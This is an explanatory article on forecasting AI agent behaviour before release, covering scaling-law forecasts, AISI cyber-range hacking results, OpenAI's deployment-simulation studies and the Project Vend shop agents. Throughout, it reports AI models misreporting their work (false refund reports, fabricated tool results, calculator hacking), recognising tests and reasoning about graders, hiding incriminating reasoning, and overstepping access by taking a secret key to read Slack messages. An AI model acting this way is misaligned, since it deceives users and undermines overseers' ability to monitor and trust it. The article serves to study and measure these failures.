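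The shop could simplify the problem by forecasting a single decision. It could take 1,000 logged conversations, stop each one when the payment service hangs, and calculate the chance that the agent's next message begins "Your refund has gone through". The ten highest values would show which kinds of conversation are most dangerous, and the line would give a rough forecast for 100,000 hung payments. This method requires a model whose provider reveals word probabilities. It would also miss false reports that are worded differently and cases where the agent first looks up the record and then misreads it.

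Jones and colleagues propose continuing this calculation after release, tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use as a warning sign. If the shop's highest probability rises from 0.01% to 1% over a few months, its engineers can step in before any customer receives a false report.

### Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet

A tail forecast predicts how the same model will behave over more queries. Forecasting a future model's behavior requires a pattern that holds across models, and researchers have found such patterns mainly in capabilities.

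The earliest *scaling laws* related a model's errors to the amount of computation used to train it. Within one family of models, the logarithm of the error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the computation rises. Each family has its own line, and most families contain only three to five sizes, which is very little data for fitting that line.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) combines data from different model families. It uses the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A single number per model, close to its average score, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three numbers accounted for about 97%. Within each family, this first number rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation,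 but some families got more ability than others from the same computation.

Ruan and colleagues then used an S-shaped curve to predict performance on harder tasks from these few numbers. With data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how GPT-4 performed as an agent on two benchmarks. Programming ability was the most important factor. GPT-4 already existed, so they were predicting results they had held back. Their method also needs the new model's scores on the simple tests, so nobody can use it until the model has been trained.

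Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by forecasting from the date. Their preferred method uses a straight line to predict the Elo rating of the best model on a given date, then an S-curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score. Elo ratings were first used in chess, and the ones used here come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

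The S-curve makes progress look slower as scores approach 100%. If a year of steady gains in Elo takes agents from 50% to 73% on a benchmark, a second year takes them to 88% and a third to 95%.

Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods on 38 existing models by fitting each to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The method based on Elo had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date. Replacing Elo with a summary of benchmark scores like the one Ruan and colleagues used reduced the error to 8.2 points. The researchers still chose Elo because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. These tests were easier than the real forecast, since some covered only two months and none of the benchmarks involved agents.

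### Scoring a forecast for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They made two because a model's score depends on its scaffold, the software that runs it as an agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in their simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. They forecast that in January 2026, agents with little engineering would solve 54% of the problems and the best agents would solve 87%.

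The best published scores at that date were a little above 80%, such as the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast of 87% was therefore about 6 points too high, which is well within the typical error from the tests on older models.

The forecast also beat the assumption that the best score would stay at 62.2%, which was off by about 19 points. Measured by squared error, the forecast's skill relative to that baseline is about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. This is a good result for a forecast made 11 months ahead, although a single forecast can't establish that a method works. It looks less impressive when measured by failures, since the best agents failed on about 19% of the problems instead of the predicted 13%.

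The forecast for lightly engineered agents was much less accurate. Around the same date, the benchmark's public leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.5 at about 74% with Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold. This was 20 points above the forecast. The comparison is rough because Pimpale and colleagues used a different simple scaffold with a limit of 50 messages, but the difference in scaffolds is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

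The forecasters had warned that this could happen. Nearly all their data came from models that improved through more training, and their method made no allowance for newer models that reason at length before acting. The forecasts implied that careful engineering would add 33 points in January 2026, but it added about 7. Anyone who used the lower forecast to judge what a small team could do with a basic scaffold would have guessed far too low.

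Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when the best agents would reach certain scores. They expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. On RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts at AI research engineering, they expected agents to match the experts around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval of nearly eight years reflects how few leading models there are to learn from, and it is too wide to be of much use to a developer who has to decide when to have safeguards ready.

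Forecasts like these are for average performance. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work by David Owen, who found that total performance on a large collection of tasks was predictable but performance on individual tasks was not. A shop could use such a trend to guess that next year's agents will handle more of its requests, but not to guess which ones.

Trends across earlier models don't help predict propensity either. Capability can be extrapolated because each leading model tends to be more able than the last. An agent's rate of false refund reports could rise or fall with each new model, depending on how the developer trained it, so a trend across the past few models may not continue.

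### A doubling time that kept shrinking

A trend that fits past models well can still fail to predict the next one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In its tests, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that success rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

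In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

The February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. This check measures how much the estimate depends on the models already in the data, so it can't show whether progress is about to speed up. AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and could not say whether the two new models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

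The tests were also becoming too easy. AISI had only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a deliberately low limit on how much text it could process. Without that limit, success rates were too high to calculate a task length. When an agent passes nearly every task, the test can show that it has improved but not by how much, so the next forecast starts from a poor measurement.

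### From no successes to every run

The sharpest break came with a harder kind of test, the *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that an agent tries to hack into. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for three OpenAI models on the institute's most difficult range, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

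The range had taken five months to build, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

With 95% confidence, a model that fails all 12 of its attempts at a task has a success rate below about 22%, and one that succeeds in all 12 has a rate above about 78%. Each limit applies only to the configuration tested, so no number of failures by GPT-5.6 Sol would have set a limit on what GPT-6 Astra could do.

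Tests that count only complete success are especially prone to such jumps. Suppose a task requires 30 steps in a row, with no chance to repair a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish the task about once in 800 attempts, and will probably score zero in a test of ordinary size. If its success rate per step rises by less than a quarter, to 99%, it will finish the task 74% of the time.

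A test with partial credit shows more of a model's progress before the jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 separate security challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. The older model clearly had some of the relevant skills, even though it scored zero on the range. But a forecaster could not have predicted from a rise of 15% to 38% on one test that results on another would go from none to all. AISI also records how many of the 32 steps a model completes on an easier range, so it can tell whether an agent failed near the start or near the end.

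A failure may also depend on a detail of the test. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview could not complete a range built around industrial equipment. AISI warned at the time that this didn't necessarily show the model was weak at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. A later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same name, so a company that tracks only model names could have relied on the outdated result.

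The conditions of the December test limit what its successes can predict. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public versions would do. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other differences from a real attack. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. Automated protection was running, but no security staff were there to respond, and one of the usual defences was off for technical reasons. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But AISI noted that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or human guidance could have improved the results.

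The range therefore measured capability under favourable conditions. It didn't measure how often an agent would attack a real company, or how likely an attack on a defended one would be to succeed. The results do show that a developer can't assume a score of zero will hold for a new model. Likewise, when the shop changes models, its 1,000 clean refund tests no longer support the 0.3% limit. They still indicate which cases to try first, but the shop can claim that limit again only after the new agent has completed 1,000 clean runs of its own.

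## Replaying past use with a new model

The shop can create those 1,000 runs from its logs by giving the new model the messages that real customers wrote to the old agent and seeing how it replies. In June 2026, OpenAI published a forecasting method based on this idea, which it calls *deployment simulation*. OpenAI could compare its forecasts with what its models did after release, whereas Jones and colleagues had checked theirs against larger sets of test queries.

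### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues begin by randomly sampling messages that users sent to the current model. They then discard everything in each conversation after the sampled message. The kettle conversation might end at the customer's ambiguous reply, "ok how long does that take?", leaving only that message, her complaint and the agent's offer of $48.

The unreleased model then writes the next response, in software meant to resemble the live product. For example, it might ask for clear confirmation at the point where the old model issued the refund.

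The researchers use an automated audit to search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on their list yet, and add any that matter. For each behaviour on the list, they write instructions for a grader, which is also a language model, and then leave those instructions unchanged. The share of responses the grader flags is the forecast rate for that behaviour. After release, the researchers run the same grader on a sample of the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

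The replay covers only one response per conversation, so it leaves out how the user would have reacted. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. The old model's earlier messages also stay in the conversation, which can put the new model in situations it would rarely reach on its own. For example, a new model that always asks "Shall I refund $48, yes or no?" would get fewer ambiguous replies than the logs contain.

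### What OpenAI tested

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The study used GPT-5 only as a source of past conversations, so it made forecasts only for the three later models.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing a tool's results and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. A false refund report would count as one of these nine.

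The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out conversations that had attached files, and those that came from business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, or the API, which a shop's software would use to call the model. The main accuracy results are therefore about chat. Some of the chats involved tools such as a web browser, but none came from an agent like the shop's.

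The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the forecasts could not have been fitted to them. The revised forecasts came too late for OpenAI to use them in deciding whether to release the model.

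### How accurate the chat forecasts were

OpenAI already had another way to compare models before release, using a set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts covered nine kinds of forbidden content, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%).

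Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Neither the old nor the new model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test gave no indication of whether the rate would rise or fall. If those three comparisons are left out, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 times. The simulation still looks better, but on very few cases. Over all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate barely changed, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

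Tests on difficult prompts can mislead because such prompts are a small and unusual part of real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts, but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses in real conversations. The simulation correctly predicted this fall.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median multiplicative error was 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times as large. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

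| | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row. The new model lied about tools three times as often as its predecessor, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. A forecast based on the old logs would have been only a third of the actual rate.

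Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, over all three releases. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts gives a correlation of about 0.87 and a median error that is also about 1.5.

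### Against the "no change" forecast

The team had predicted that the simulation would beat "no change" for GPT-5.4. It did so on 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average. The average used log-likelihood, so a few common behaviours decided the result. Compared with "no change", the simulation did best on lying about tools and worst on fabricated facts, which it predicted would halve but which rose by a fifth. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have beaten "no change" on average.

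Correcting a clerical error changed which forecast was more accurate. The team had first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. That error made the "no change" forecast look worse than the simulation, though chance could explain the difference. After the correction, the simulation was the less accurate of the two.

Williams and colleagues also found and corrected a mistake in the rates they had estimated from the difficult prompts. The simulation had outperformed those estimates for eight of the nine kinds of forbidden content, but after the correction it did so for six. Because the team made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the remaining advantage as confirmed.

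The simulation did better against a forecast of "no change" when rates had changed substantially. Its error was smaller for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Scoring only the large changes favours the simulation, for the reason given earlier. The simulation also has errors of its own, so it is less likely to beat the old rate when a new model behaves much like its predecessor and the old rate is still nearly right.

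Simulating both models and using only the relative change between them can reduce those errors. For harassment, the simulated rate fell slightly, from 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Both figures are well below the real rates, so the simulation probably missed some cases for both models. Applying the simulated fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. Across the nine kinds of forbidden content, however, this adjustment would have made forecasts worse about as often as it improved them.

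### The largest miss

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI forecast a rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The forecast also predicted a fall when the rate in fact rose. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved when the rate was about to triple. Predicting no change would have been off by a factor of only 3.2. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

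Calculator hacking is also the best example of the method finding a behaviour nobody had listed. The team later found it by running their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during these releases, and it was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rarer one. For GPT-5.4, an audit of the real conversations found nothing new, as the team had predicted.

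### Changed conversations or an unfaithful environment

A forecast like this can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model or because the simulation doesn't behave like the live product. Williams and colleagues separate these two causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any gap between the simulated rate and the real one must come from the simulated environment or from chance.

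The two errors multiply:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate),

where both rates on the right-hand side that aren't labelled "real" come from the simulation. The first ratio measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment.

The environment caused most of the worst errors. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest error for any of the 20 behaviours would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 (21 divided by 2.5).

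The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated responses through different software from the live product's, which they say they have since fixed. A company can repair its own software, so this is better news than an error caused by what users ask, which it can't control.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports a later check of the environment. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations using GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, showed no calculator hacking. Given the previous miss, this result needs checking against real conversations.

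Changes in the conversations also mattered, though less. Behaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation may reflect updates to the system prompt. Williams and colleagues sampled old conversations from a long period, and they now think that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

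### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, which is common in staged tests. Williams and colleagues gave complete GPT-5.2 trajectories to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also looked for *metagaming*, in which a model discusses in its written reasoning how it will be graded or monitored.

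| | Detector labels it a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software problems) | 100.00% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

In every group of traditional tests, the detector labelled at least 98.9% of trajectories as tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests were from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

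The table also shows why detection alone is a poor measure of how much a test distorts behaviour. Mathematics problems are easy to recognise as tests, but the model rarely reasoned about its graders while solving them. It did so most of the time in the scheming tests, and in 26.8% of those runs it said outright that someone was testing its alignment, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. A low rate of scheming in such a test is therefore weak evidence about real use.

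The simulated conversations had an advantage in this comparison, since GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had started. A new model has to continue conversations its predecessor started, which may look less natural to it. A reply under Williams and colleagues' forum post said that tool errors, and files someone had edited since the model last looked at them, can also arouse suspicion. Both happen in real use, so a simulation without broken tools could make a model less suspicious than it would be there.

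### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat often requires only its text, but an agent's next step depends on files, databases and services that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk causing the harm being forecast. For example, a shop that replayed last month's refunds with its real payment service could pay the customers again.

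Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to make up the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 trajectories of OpenAI employees using Codex. The simulator had four aids:

- the original trajectory, so that it could return the same result if the new model made the same request
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run many commands for real
- a searchable collection of earlier tool requests and their results
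- access to online services that let it read data but not change anything

As a test of realism, GPT-5.4 was given the real and simulated endings of the same trajectory and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time with none of the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Guessing would give 50%.

This is a large improvement, but it mostly shows that typical endings look right. If misbehaviour happens mainly after an unusual service failure that occurs once in 5,000 runs, a simulator that never produced this failure could still fool the judge almost every time, and the forecast would miss the behaviour. The original trajectory helps because it records the failures that occurred. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

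The record is less useful when the new model does something different from the old one. In the hung-payment case, the log shows that the service didn't respond to the refund request. Suppose the old agent then told the customer that her money was on its way, without looking up the payment. If the new agent does look it up, the simulator has to invent a result because the log doesn't contain one. The new agent would reply differently depending on whether that result was "paid" or "not found".

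Researchers can check the simulated tools more closely by replaying a model's own work and comparing the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 in Codex, the rates were similar, and the differences were only just small enough to be due to chance. This supports the simulation for a model already in use but does not test a forecast for a new one.

### The agent forecasts that nobody scored

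OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.5 would show slightly more misaligned behaviour in Codex than GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. It put serious cases at 0.01% of responses for both models. Serious cases are those a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a score for this forecast. Williams and colleagues plot the predictions for GPT-5.5 agents but not the outcomes. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it could not fairly check its *chat* forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. The card's discussion of coding agents doesn't compare the GPT-5.5 forecast with real use either.

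The closest thing to a check against real outcomes comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted that it would take seriously misaligned actions in Codex more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then saw "increases of similar magnitude" when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. This is encouraging, but the card gives no figures for the comparison. Some of the replayed work also came from employees using a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the old model's work.

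OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the latest and most detailed forecast. The company replayed 54,218 Codex tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The grader flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's responses (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%), a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the uncertainty from chance alone gives a range of about 30% to 69% for that reduction. In one flagged response, the user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

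The 53% calls for caution because the grader judges misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Some flags may therefore be missing because the grader didn't notice the misbehaviour.

Astra also showed more evaluation awareness. Its reasoning suggested that it recognised a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the several models that did the original work. Serious flags still fell by about 57% among tasks where neither model showed evaluation awareness, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Rates of evaluation awareness were nearly identical in simulated and real chats, but this match does not hold for agents. Metagaming, however, was almost equally common in the simulation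 and in real use.

A GPT-5.6 Sol judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% of the time for Astra, compared with 49.5% in the first study. The first study used a weaker judge, so these figures don't show whether the newer judge is better at spotting simulations or the simulations have become less convincing.

A grader can also miss misbehaviour that its instructions don't cover. In tests for the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the grader's instructions. The grader still flagged something wrong in most of the serious cases, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious. At the time, staff mainly reviewed the cases rated serious, so they could have missed a new kind of misbehaviour.

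OpenAI keeps improving its simulation, graders and severity scale, and each improvement makes the previous forecast harder to check. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the old grader and running it once on the new model's real conversations, even if the developer has a better grader by then. The shop can do the same by saving its grader's exact instructions and the version of the model that runs them.

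### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public ones. The best-known collection, WildChat, contains a million conversations from people who got free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with OpenAI's real rates.

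Forecasts based on WildChat had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time. An outside auditor could use WildChat to tell a common behaviour from a rare one, but would often be wrong about which of two similar models is better.

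Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The error will probably rise more for behaviours that depend on intent. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which covers more models, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Without the reasoning, a grader can hardly tell when a confident answer hides doubt.

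Forecasts based on WildChat were least accurate for the behaviours closest to agents' work. For six such behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll picked out, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, the average error was about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours, although a few very large errors can dominate an average of ratios. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were a single greeting. Such conversations are weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it works for an hour with a company's files.

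Old conversations can still reveal new behaviour, because the users' questions only have to give the model an opportunity for it. WildChat predates GPT-5.1, but replaying its conversations with that model produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, but the researchers don't know which. The grader was an OpenAI model that may have favoured OpenAI's models, and no other company has published real rates to check the ranking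 against.

A shop's own conversations are better data for its purposes than WildChat. Even 2,000 refund conversations would contain its customers' wording, its returns policy and its broken payment service. That is too few to measure rare failures, but the shop could see whether the new model asks for a clear yes more often than the old one.

### Rare failures and new tools

Replaying conversations can only find failures that appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing one.

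Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then reweighting the results to correct for it. Suppose payments fail in 1% of the shop's conversations, and the new agent gives a false refund report in 2% of those and nowhere else. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 100 failed payments and two false reports, too few to estimate the rate reliably. If the shop instead replayed 5,000 conversations with failed payments and 5,000 without, it would expect about 100 false reports. Weighting the two groups by their real shares gives an overall rate of 1% × 2% + 99% × 0% = 0.02%, now estimated from about 100 false reports instead of two.

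This works only if the shop knows which conversations are risky and has enough of them. Extrapolating the tail, as Jones and colleagues did, needs less data but assumes that the tail follows a particular curve. Neither approach helps if the failure depends on a situation that has never occurred.

New tools create such situations. Successive ChatGPT models served similar users in similar ways, which may be why changes in the conversations caused so little of the error. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If the shop lets its new agent issue store credit, customers will start asking for it, and some will try to get both the credit and the refund. No old conversation contains these requests, so the shop would have to write tests for them itself.

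## What agents have done outside the laboratory

Writing tests for a new situation means guessing what customers will do in it. Andon Labs, a company that puts agents in charge of small businesses, made such guesses in early 2025 when it built a simulated vending-machine business. That spring it helped Anthropic set up a real shop run by an agent, so the guesses can be compared with what the shop's customers did.

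### A simulated shop and a real one

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500, charged it $2 a day and let it act for up to 2,000 messages. The agent had to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices and keep a vending machine full. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies. A formula simulated the customers, calculating each day's sales from prices, the weather, the date and the range of products. For example, if a drink normally sold ten cans a day and had a price elasticity of −1.5, raising its price by 20% would cut sales by 30%, to seven cans.

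Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 in cash and inventory at the end of five runs. A person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, and failed to stock the machine. It then declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI because the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

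Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the real shop went. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment in the company's San Francisco office.

| | Simulated business | Office shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and eight others | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A demand formula | Anthropic staff, who could message the agent |
| Wholesalers | GPT-4o | Andon Labs staff, without the agent knowing |
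| Length | Up to 2,000 messages, five runs per model | About a month, once |
| Result for Claude | Average profit of about $1,700 | A loss |

The agent lost money through ordinary trading, whereas someone who had seen only the simulation would probably have forecast a profit unless the agent had one of its collapses. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. It priced tungsten cubes, an office craze, without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It passed up $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, the agent said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

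The simulation used a demand formula in place of customers who could ask for discounts, so no number of runs would have measured how readily the agent gave them. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told PYMNTS, in *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, that the biggest reason for the difference between simulated and real-world results was that human customers could interact with the agent.

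The shop's strangest episode was easier to foresee. On March 31, 2025, the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When people questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode. But agents in the simulation had also lost track of their circumstances during long runs and sent alarmed emails, so a forecaster could have warned of an episode of this kind, though not of its details.

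The comparison is imperfect because the shop used a newer model than the simulation and ran only once. The shop's customers were Anthropic employees who began trying to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, so its losses may not predict the results in an office where people only want to buy snacks.

### What happened as the shops changed

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines, run by agents built on six models and used by more than 500 people. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in. In most deployments, people tried to trick the agent several times a day. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000.

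Some failures came from the scaffold. It showed the agent only a customer's display name, so people copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No laptops changed hands, because a person had to approve each purchase. A test of the model alone would not have revealed the display-name problem or the effect of the approval step.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a large improvement by December, when weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. But by then Anthropic and Andon Labs had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, added a customer database and better search tools, and told the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The staff who bought from the agent had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. The record therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from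 the new models.

Anthropic added a second agent as the shop's chief executive, partly to stop the first from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the full price. A forecaster who correctly predicted fewer discounts could still have been wrong about whether the shop was giving away less money.

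*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Petersson as saying of the machine in June 2026, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". An Andon Labs agent did less well in a test at Fortune magazine, where about 25 journalists asked it to buy supplies for a conference. It turned down requests for firearms and a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But under dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the event. Agents in the 2025 simulation had also been wrong about the state of their orders, but that simulation did not test them with many people making requests at once.

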